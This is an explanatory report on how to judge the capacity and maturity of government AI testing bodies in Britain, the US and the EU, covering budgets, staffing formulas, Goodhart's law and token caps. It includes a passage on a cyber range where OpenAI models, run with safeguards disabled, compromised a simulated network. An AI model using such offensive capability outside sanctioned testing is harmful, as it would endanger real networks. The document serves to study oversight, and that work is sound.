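# Measuring the maturity and capacity of government AI testing bodies

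## Government AI testing bodies and the meaning of capacity

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models itself, or has a duty to. Until late 2023, governments relied largely on developers' own accounts of what such models could do. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's body as prime minister, defended it in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), arguing that companies should not "mark their own homework". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries.

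These bodies work mostly on frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Their basic product is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the trained refusals and filters meant to stop a model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack. An evaluation done before the public can use the model is called a pre-deployment test.

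It is hard to judge from outside how well any of these bodies does its work. The British one shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Legislators and journalists therefore rely on visible measures, such as budget, headcount or the number of models tested, and can easily read too much into them.

### The three main bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before and after release, but has no legal power to require developers to provide them.

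The US centre sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It also dates from November 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its renaming as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* recounts. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is a presidential order telling agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) covers. The second renaming changed little else. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence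 (CAISSI)* lists almost word for word the same duties that SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduced after the first renaming. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses the systems of foreign adversaries.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and placed it in its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The office's main task is to supervise general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and testing is secondary to that role. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would carry out these evaluations had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan,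 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### One test, from request to minister

A recent UK AISI test, Zero Energy, shows the stages of the work. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model acts as the attacker.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the change of name, explains that the institute picks systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of training computation as a rough guide. The institute then needs the developer's consent. For Zero Energy, it tested three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It had far more access than an ordinary customer. It ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and OpenAI stated that the testers had worked with a pre-release version.

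Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the simulated company network, far longer than the test took to run, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. The institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. Unlike earlier ranges, the network had no weakness planted for the model to find, so a model could succeed only by finding a route that the designers did not know.

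GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in the 11 attempts that it completed; an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Testers repeat runs because a single success may be luck, and even 12 successes out of 12 leave some doubt, since a model with a true success rate of about 78% would achieve that about 5% of the time. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Twelve such runs cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' time.

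A raw score needs interpretation before it becomes a finding. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, by the AI Security Institute's own account, a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, though no login credentials. The test therefore measured what a model can do once inside a network, not whether it could get in. The institute also treats the result as a minimum, because better elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and larger budgets) might have drawn out more. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore claims only that these models can compromise a more secure simulated network without human help when nothing restrains them.

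The institute published this on 1 December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had the findings before he spoke about AI to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. He also had a four-page letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters dispatch, quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The same day Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The NCSC used the test results to press companies to take unneeded systems off the internet and retire old ones they cannot patch.

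### Capacity, maturity and indicator

Capacity is the amount and difficulty of testing that a body can carry out in a given time. A body that can put a hundred multiple-choice questions to fifty models in a month can do a lot of very easy testing, while one that can build a test like Zero Energy can do a small amount of hard testing. The same test also becomes easier for better models. The institute expected its new range to remain unsolved for months, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. A test that the best models always solve can no longer be used to compare them, so a body that kept the same people and tests would lose capacity as models improved.

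Maturity is how reliably a body can repeat its work to a known standard when staff, leaders or governments change. Maturity and capacity don't always match. The New York Times found people at the UK AISI who had turned down far higher pay at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Staff on a tour of duty eventually leave, so if only five of them know how to build a cyber range and the method isn't written down, the body has high capacity but low maturity. A small office with written procedures, trained deputies and a steady budget, which does modest tests equally well every year, has low capacity but high maturity.

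Changes of government test the maturity of these bodies, but they have provided little evidence so far. The UK AISI has continued under three prime ministers. The US centre has survived one change of administration, though it has been renamed twice and its mission has moved from safety towards national security and competition. Survival is weaker evidence of maturity than it looks, because maturity concerns the standard of the work, and few outsiders have seen enough of the work from before and after these changes to compare.

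An indicator is an observable quantity that stands in for capacity or maturity, neither of which can be observed directly. Doctors use body temperature in the same way as an indicator of infection. It is useful, but they need other evidence too.

### The chain from money to decisions

The stages of the Zero Energy test belong to a longer chain. Money and authority buy four things: staff, computing power, tools, and access to models. With these the body runs tests. Tests produce findings, and findings may change decisions by a developer, a ministry or a security agency. Each indicator measures the chain at one point:

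| Indicator | Place on the chain | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money | Input |
| Statutory powers (powers written into law) | Authority | Input |
| Technical staff | What money and authority buy | Input |
| Computing power | What money and authority buy | Input |
| Testing tools | What money and authority buy | Input; output when others adopt them |
| Access to unreleased models | What money and authority buy | Input |
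| Number of models tested | Tests | Output |
| Time from founding to first published evaluation | From money to findings | Output |
| Accuracy and security of the tests | Between tests and findings | Quality of output |
| Influence on decisions | Decisions | Outcome |

An indicator measures one step in the chain from funding to policy decisions and gives only weak evidence about later steps, because any step can fail. A testing body can receive money from a ministry but have too few applicants to spend it. A body with plenty of engineers can lack a model to test, and a minister can ignore sound findings.

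The three main bodies also start at different points in the chain, so any single indicator overrates one and underrates another. The UK AISI started with money and then gained access by persuasion. The EU AI Office started with authority, so it looks strong when bodies are compared on legal powers and weak when they are compared on staff. The US centre has little money or authority. It relies on voluntary agreements and has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports.

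Later links in the chain also affect earlier ones. Developers who are free to refuse access are more likely to grant it to a tester whose earlier findings helped them. Good findings can also bring in money. Amid alarm over AI-enabled hacking, the government promised the institute a further £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A large budget can therefore be a reward for past capacity as well as a source of future capacity, and an observer can't tell which from the total alone.

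### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Input indicators count what a body receives or buys. Output indicators count what it produces, such as evaluations and published reports. Outcome indicators record changes that result from the work, such as a developer repairing a safeguard after testers broke it.

Inputs are the easiest to find, since budgets and job titles are usually public from the first day. But they exist before the body has tested anything, and two bodies with equal budgets can differ greatly in what they achieve. Outputs are a closer measure of capacity, but counting them gives a hard test the same weight as an easy one.

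The public pays for outcomes, but they are the hardest to attribute to anyone. The Cabinet committee is an example. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) traces Burnham's concern to conversations with the UK AISI and the heads of AI companies. But in the preceding week a cyberattack, which the government believes AI tools enabled, had knocked out online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. Zero Energy may have been decisive or merely come before the decision. The same doubt applies to the NCSC's advice. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, concedes that only the urgency of the advice is new. Outcome indicators also miss the success of a careful test that finds no cause for alarm, because the release goes ahead as planned and no decision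 changes, even though the government has learned something.

### Goodhart's law

Indicators have a further weakness, which appears only when someone uses them to judge a body. It is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it as a means of control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the same mechanism applies elsewhere. An indicator normally rises and falls with the thing it stands for, because the usual way to raise it is to have more of that thing. Once money or prestige depends on the indicator, the body has a reason to look for an easier way to raise it, and if one exists, the indicator stops tracking what it stands for.

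The number of models tested is a good example, because a testing body can already raise it by running lighter tests. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons* document describes a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. Light tests are automated and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the written report. Standard tests add manual work and some probing by experts, and the testing alone takes another one to two weeks. Elevated tests, which include full attempts by experts to break the model and sometimes controlled studies with human participants, can take several weeks.

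Suppose one team works 48 weeks a year, testing one model at a time. If it runs elevated tests, which take six weeks each, it can test eight models a year. If it switches to light tests, which take a week and a half each, it can test 32. The count quadruples with the same staff, budget and skill, but the government learns less about each model. The institute describes light tests as having low accuracy and giving little confidence that they have reached the limit of what a model can do. Zero Energy, which took five months to build, would add three models to the count, the same as three light tests.

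The switch is hypothetical. The institute designed light tests as a screen. A worrying result triggers a deeper test, so for screening, more light tests are better. But the institute left open how far a light test can substitute for a deep one, and it warned of false negatives, where a light test misses an ability that a longer test would find. A body whose funding depended on the count would have an incentive to decide that light tests were good enough.

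Publishing a separate count for each tier would help, because readers would see the team's elevated tests fall from eight to none. It would not remove the problem, because the body itself decides which tier a test belongs to. Outsiders would also need to know how long each test took, how many attempts the model had, and the token budget for each attempt (the amount of text the model may read and write).

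## Budgets and technical staff

Governments and journalists use the word "budget" for several different sums. In the United States, the president requests money, Congress may pass a law authorising a yearly amount, and Congress then appropriates money, which is the step that allows an agency to spend. An agency can also borrow from another part of government. Spending comes last, and it can fall short of the appropriation. These are the main figures in circulation, and none of them is a record of spending:

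| Body | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10m a year | Appropriation |
| US centre | $10m over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Loan |
| US centre | $27m for fiscal 2027 | President's request |
| US centre | $20m a year | Proposed authorisation |
| US centre | $100m a year | Proposals in Congress, not adopted |
| UK AISI | £100m | Initial funding |
| UK AISI | £66m a year | Yearly allocation |
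| UK AISI | £360m | Multi-year total |
| UK AISI | £120m | Pledge of October 2026 |

### Money for the US centre

The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). In the statement accompanying the spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI work, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, so NIST could have given the centre less. Congress also gave NIST the new task of evaluating American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* (2026).

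The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that argues for a larger centre, spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 and estimates the centre's 2026 resources at $15 million. The fund made the loan mainly for testing models and developing ways to manage their risks. That purpose is narrower than the centre's present one, but the think tank counts the loan because the work overlaps.

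MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the agency that runs the fund set a minimum repayment of 50% for new projects in February 2024, and has favoured full repayment since May 2025. If the 50% minimum applies to the centre, it will have to repay at least $5 million of the loan from its later budgets. The loan covered nothing after September 2026, so the $15 million figure is now out of date.

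For fiscal 2027 the president requested $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The administration prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks surprised much of the government. The increase would come while the rest of NIST shrinks. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show funding for its laboratory programmes falling from $843.9 million in 2026 to $729.2 million under the president's request, and to $725.4 million in the House version. The Institute for Progress suggests that NIST could top up the centre from its research account, about 70% of which is flexible, but doing so would get harder as the account shrinks.

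The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its fiscal 2027 bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. A stopgap bill the committee published would provide funding until a full-year law passed, or until 11 December 2026 at the latest. Stopgaps usually hold agencies near the previous year's level, so the $27 million was still only a request in mid-November.

The $20 million figure comes from a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law. The House science committee advanced the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, the centre gets nothing until Congress appropriates the money. The figure is not an estimate of what the centre needs, because a procedural rule stops such bills from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the House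 Committee on Appropriations, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains.

Obernolte told a hearing in July that the centre would probably need close to $100 million a year. He and Representative Lori Trahan put that sum in a draft of a broader AI bill. An attempt to add it to the smaller bill failed, though accounts differ on how. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered the amendment and withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources say the ceiling stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

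### Money for the UK AISI

The British institute started with £100 million, or about $125 million at the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The memo lists this sum next to the US centre's annual budget of $10 million, but the two are not directly comparable because the £100 million was a starting fund. The comparable British figure is the £66 million a year that the institute now reports.

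In May 2026 The New York Times reported total funding of £360 million, about $480 million, without saying which years it covers. At £66 million a year, that would last about five and a half years. If it includes the original £100 million, the remaining £260 million would last about four. The government pledged a further £120 million five months after the article, so the total is also out of date.

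The AI Security Institute's money also pays for more than testing. The institute says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, and it runs policy, operations and strategy teams as well as technical ones. Its priority access to public supercomputers, meanwhile, is worth far more than its annual budget. The size of a testing body's budget may therefore reflect what else the government chooses to fund through it as much as how much testing the government buys.

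### Six times or eight times as much

Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding of the US centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Both figures are roughly right, and the loan accounts for the difference between them.

The New York Times' conversion of £360 million into $480 million implies a rate of about $1.33 to the pound, which makes £66 million worth $88 million. Then:

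- With the loan, the US centre had $15 million, and 88 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.9.
- Without the loan, it had $10 million, and 88 ÷ 10 = 8.8.

At the $1.25 to the pound used in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, £66 million is $82.5 million and the two ratios are 5.5 and 8.25, so "about one-eighth" slightly overstates the US centre's relative budget. The exchange rate changes the answer by about 7%, while the loan changes it by half. The memo puts the American budget at "roughly one-tenth" of the British one, a looser rounding.

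Now that the loan has run out, the higher ratio is more accurate. If Congress provided the full $27 million, the ratio would fall to about 3.3. Counting all $55 million of NIST's AI money would lower it to 1.6, but this would be a mistake because much of that money pays for work elsewhere in NIST, including standards and deepfake research, that has little to do with frontier models.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. Budget share is a fair measure of political priority but a poor measure of capacity, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times more in a country with ten times the budget.

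### What a post costs

Money becomes capacity mainly by paying people, so it helps to know how many people a given budget can support. The Institute for Progress published its assumptions in 2026, and they can be followed step by step:

1. Start with a salary of $195,200. This is the top of GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale, for Washington in 2025.
2. Multiply by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. This gives about $350,000. The multiplier comes from NIST's own ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, which was 1.78.
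3. Add 10% for other overhead, which gives $385,000.
4. Add 10% of that $385,000 for contracts and grants, or $38,500.
5. Add 8% of the same $385,000 for computing, or $30,800.

The total is about $454,300 per post, or in one line:

cost per post = $350,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ $454,300

The think tank used the model to work out what a given staff would cost. Running it backwards, by dividing a budget by $454,300, gives the number of posts that the budget can support:

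| Annual money | Posts supported |
|---|---|
| $10m (appropriation alone) | 22 |
| $15m (with the loan) | 33 |
| $20m (proposed authorisation) | 44 |
| $27m (president's request) | 59 |
| $84m (the think tank's full estimate) | 185 |
| $100m (Obernolte's figure) | 220 |

The third step is ambiguous because the think tank calls the 10% a "salary buffer". If the 10% applies only to the salary, a post costs about $436,000 and $15 million pays for 34 posts. Using one salary for every post matters more because, as the think tank acknowledges, it overstates the pay of administrators and understates that of senior technical staff, who can earn more than GS-15 under special hiring rules.

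The estimate of 33 fits the only published comparison of the two bodies' staff, in which Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people as the US centre. If the institute has 100 people, the centre has at most 33. But Transformer doesn't say whom it counted. If the institute has 150 people in all, the centre could have nearly 50, who would cost about $23 million under this model, far more than the centre had. The agreement is therefore encouraging but doesn't show that the model is accurate.

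Britain's figures are a reason to be cautious about estimating technical staff from a budget. Under the model, the institute's $88 million a year could support about 194 posts, nearly twice the "100+" technical staff it reports. British pay can't explain the gap, since The New York Times reports a limit of £145,000 (about $195,000) for everyone below the senior leaders, and the American model uses almost exactly that sum as the average. A large part of the British money must therefore go to staff not counted as technical, or to things other than staff.

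### Two estimates of what testing should cost

The Institute for Progress also estimated what the US centre would need in order to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, asks of it. A limited version, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, close to the president's request. The full version would cost $84 million. Its four main areas of work come to $52 million:

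- $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations
- $10.2 million for sharing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry
- $3.5 million for bringing technical experts into government

At $350,000 each, $52 million pays for about 149 posts. Overhead, contracts and computing bring this to about $67.5 million, which leaves $16.5 million of the $84 million total for leaders and support staff, or about 36 posts. However, the think tank's own rule of one support post for every six to ten technical posts gives only 15 to 25. The published summary therefore accounts for between $74 million and $79 million of the total, and the rest must depend on details in the accompanying spreadsheet.

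The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The annual cost for each technical employee is about $840,000 at the low end of both ranges and $1.03 million at the high end. The same calculation for the Institute for Progress's full version, using its 149 posts, gives about $560,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the memo's plan for emergency duties and a highly secure computing facility.

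Both $84 million and Obernolte's $100 million fall inside the memo's range, but they support it less than it seems. The Institute for Progress checked its staffing against peers such as the UK AISI, so it is unsurprising that its total is close to the British institute's $88 million. Both documents also argue for a bigger centre. They are most useful for showing which costs a small budget leaves out. For example, the think tank expects the limited version to have little capacity to work with industry and international partners.

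A budget increase in one year may not lead to more testing until the next year or the one after, and neither estimate implies otherwise. The memo places recruitment of the 80 to 150 technical staff 12 to 18 months into the expansion.

### What a headcount leaves out

Headcount is a more direct measure of capacity than budget, since people do the testing. But the count depends on who is considered technical. Programmers who build test software clearly are, but it is less clear whether to include biologists who judge a model's answers or engineers who keep the computers running. A body can therefore raise its technical headcount without hiring anyone by broadening its definition.

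Published staff figures for the British institute don't quite match. Its website claims more than 100 technical staff and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, but the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026. The most likely explanation is rounding. The Institute for Progress says that its ratio of six to ten technical staff per support post is in line with the British institute's. With 100 technical staff, that implies 10 to 17 support staff and a total of 110 to 117, which a reporter could reasonably call roughly 100. The total could be higher if policy staff are not counted as support staff.

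Either way, the institute has grown quickly. If it grew from nothing at its founding to 100 people by May 2026, it gained just over three people a month on average. The real rate was probably a little lower, since the institute is unlikely to have started with nobody. Its growth since then is harder to track because "100+" is a minimum, which would remain accurate if the technical staff grew for years or fell from 250 to 101.

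A headcount also does not show how many people test models. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists other work by the US centre, whose staff write guidelines for evaluators, chair a taskforce of national security agencies and manage partnerships with outside organisations. They had also received about 400 submissions on the security of AI agents, and were helping to run workshops on the use of AI in healthcare, education and finance. This work may be worthwhile, but it takes time from a small staff.

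The two cost estimates roughly indicate what share of staff can work on testing. In the Institute for Progress's full version, about 39 of the 185 posts (21%) are for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, and another 70 (38%) are for developing evaluations and standards. A centre of 33 with the same shares would have about seven people monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, and 12 or 13 developing evaluations and standards. The Federation of American Scientists gives ranges for each type of staff, with at least 10% in policy and at least 15% in support. That leaves at most 75% for research and security work, even in a body designed around testing.

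The remaining testers are spread over several subjects. The British institute lists seven research areas, ranging from cyber misuse to AI's influence on people's opinions. An even split of 100 technical staff would give each area about 14 people. The US centre assesses cyber, chemical and biological risks, general abilities, the security of AI agents and Chinese models. An even split of 33 people across these six subjects would give each five or six, including those who don't test, and one resignation from a team that small can end work on a subject.

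The US centre's capacity is somewhat larger than its headcount suggests. Its taskforce includes the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, whose specialists can help with tests that the centre's staff could not design alone. Other agencies can also pay it to run evaluations for them or lend it employees, though the Institute for Progress considers staff loans a piecemeal solution.

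Seniority matters too, because an experienced researcher can often tell which tests are worth running and whether to trust the results, but a headcount gives that researcher the same weight as a new graduate. The US centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. The British institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

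A few departures can do disproportionate damage. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from October 2026 that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials out of the US centre. They are 9% of its staff of 33 but may be most of its leadership, and the centre has already lost two directors since April. The Associated Press also reports departures but doesn't say how many.

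Staff turnover can reduce a testing body's capacity even when its headcount is stable. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the US centre should recruit people for "tours of duty", an expression some British staff also used. A body with 100 people who each stay for two years must hire 50 people a year to keep its size. If each recruit takes three months to become productive, the body loses 12.5 person-years of work a year, an eighth of its nominal capacity. Recruitment is also difficult. Kratsios said that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and NIST ended its March presentation by asking its advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster.

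A body could make its staffing much clearer by also reporting how many staff spend most of their time building or running tests, how many work on each subject, how many posts are vacant and how many people left during the year. Readers would still learn little about skill from these figures, but they would be far less likely to misread them than a total such as "100+".

### From staff to evaluations

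A simple formula connects the headcount to the amount of testing a body can do:

N = (S × f × W) ÷ p

Here N is the number of evaluations per year, S is the number of staff, f is the share of their time that they spend building and running tests, W is the number of working weeks in a year, and p is the number of person-weeks per evaluation. A person-week is one person's work for one week.

If the US centre's 33 staff spend half of their time building and running tests and work 48 weeks a year, the centre has 33 × 0.5 × 48 = 792 person-weeks a year for testing. The assumed half is a little below the 59% that the Institute for Progress's plan gives to monitoring, evaluations and standards together.

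An evaluation takes staff time both to build the test and to run it. If four people need six weeks to run a thorough test, that is 24 person-weeks. If four people need 20 weeks to build it, about as long as the British institute spent on Zero Energy, that is another 80 person-weeks. If the centre uses the test on three models, building adds about 27 person-weeks to each evaluation, so p is about 51. The centre can then do about 16 such evaluations a year. On the same assumptions, the British institute can do about 47 with 100 staff.

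These numbers are only as good as the assumptions, and some of the assumptions matter more than the staff count:

- If the centre's staff spend a quarter of their time on testing instead of half, it does about eight evaluations a year.
- If the centre can use each test on 20 models instead of three, building costs only four person-weeks per evaluation, and it does about 28 a year.
- If it runs only light, ready-made tests that take two people a week and a half, p falls to three and it does 264 a year, over five times as many as the British institute's 47 thorough ones.

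The number of staff a testing body needs depends partly on how long its tests stay useful. The Institute for Progress assumes that evaluations can run for many years before needing major updates, so a body can do most of its building early and then move its engineers to other work. That may hold for some subjects, but in cybersecurity, Zero Energy stopped being useful for comparing the best models almost immediately. If other hard tests stop being useful as quickly, the think tank's staffing estimate is too low.

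The formula also treats staff as interchangeable, but a cyber specialist with a free month can't run a biology test, so it is better to apply the formula to one subject at a time. For a team of five, the same assumptions give only two or three thorough evaluations a year.

Outsiders can use the formula to check whether a body has enough staff for the evaluations it claims. Suppose a body with 33 staff claims 40 thorough evaluations in a year, at 51 person-weeks each. That would take 2,040 person-weeks, but 33 people working 48 weeks have only 1,584, even if they do nothing else. Either the tests were lighter than claimed, or people outside the headcount did part of the work.

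## Computing power for tests

The staff formula leaves out computing power, which every evaluation also uses. Running the model under test uses most of it. One attempt at a long task can take tens of millions of tokens, and testers usually run several. A cyber test also needs servers to host the simulated network, ideally with a fresh copy for each attempt so that changes made in one don't affect another.

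Testing bodies also need computing power for their own research. For example, AISI's blog lists an October 2026 study of open-weight protein models (models that anyone can download and run). The study examined whether filtering the training data makes such models safer, and whether further training undoes the protection. Work like this can involve training models as well as running them.

### Where the computing comes from

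A body that owns its hardware can decide what runs on it and when, but has to buy, house and replace it. A body with access to national machines avoids those costs but shares the machines with other researchers. Both arrangements may be of little use for testing the best commercial models, because developers rarely hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Instead, the tester sends requests to the developer's servers, and the developer charges by the token, offers credits or waives the charge.

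Free access from a developer gives a testing body capacity that doesn't show up in its budget, but the developer can withdraw it. Published test costs may also not be what a body spent. The UK AISI reports what some of its test runs cost, but not whether it paid for them.

The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, in the national AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. That sum is the value of the machines, whatever share of them the institute uses. If the machines last five years, a year of their full use is worth £300 million. The institute would then get £3 million of computing a year if it used 1% of the time, or £30 million if it used 10%.

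Even a large share of public computing power would do little to help the institute test closed models. It can't run GPT-6.2 Astra on a British supercomputer unless OpenAI supplies the weights. Public machines are more useful for research and for testing open-weight models such as Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the institute and the US centre assessed together in July 2026.

A better indicator is test-time computing, the amount of computing a model is allowed to use during a test. Outsiders can work out its upper limit by multiplying the token cap for each attempt by the number of attempts per task and the number of tasks. The meaning of the result depends on whether a higher cap would have changed the score.

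### What happens when testers raise the cap

For a long time higher caps made little difference, because models that had not solved a task early rarely solved it later. In March 2026, the UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, found that this had changed. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. The UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condenses a model's earlier work so that the model can continue after filling its working memory.

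According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

Each further gain in success rate takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens double. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The institute cautions that its samples were too small to pin down the true success rates.

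A larger study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, followed in July. It expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When AISI raised the cap on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. The cap therefore affects both how capable models look and how fast they seem to be improving.

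This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the institute's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens. Across its cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, the institute found that a task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Its rounded examples (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week) are only a loose guide because they rise faster than that.

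The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours and that only six tasks were eight hours or more. Unless the institute had added longer tasks by July, the figure extrapolates beyond anything it tested. The finding that the horizon rises with the cap is much better supported than the 14-hour figure.

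The institute kept the low cap so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. A test with a low cap can therefore be useful for following a trend even if it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

### Where extra tokens don't help

The effect is much weaker in some subjects than in others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They gave each model ten attempts per task, and in half of these they told the model whether its answers were right. They then compared the usual token cap with a much higher one:

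| Benchmark | Usual cap | Raised cap | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1m | 10m | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5m | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3m | 10m | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16m | 30m | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10m | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token caps are already high. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on these benchmarks when starting from a cap of 1 million tokens. HealthBench's usual cap is tiny, but models still gained almost nothing from more tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

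The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on 12 tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and take repeated steps), so a better one might produce gains where theirs did not. They also reused the institute's cyber results, in which all ten models tested on 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

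Testers can also split the same number of tokens across ten short attempts instead of making one long one. On HealthBench this raised the share of tasks solved from 50% to 78%, but on FrontierMath it added only three percentage points, and three of the newer models did worse. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which overstates performance where a user could not tell which answer was right.

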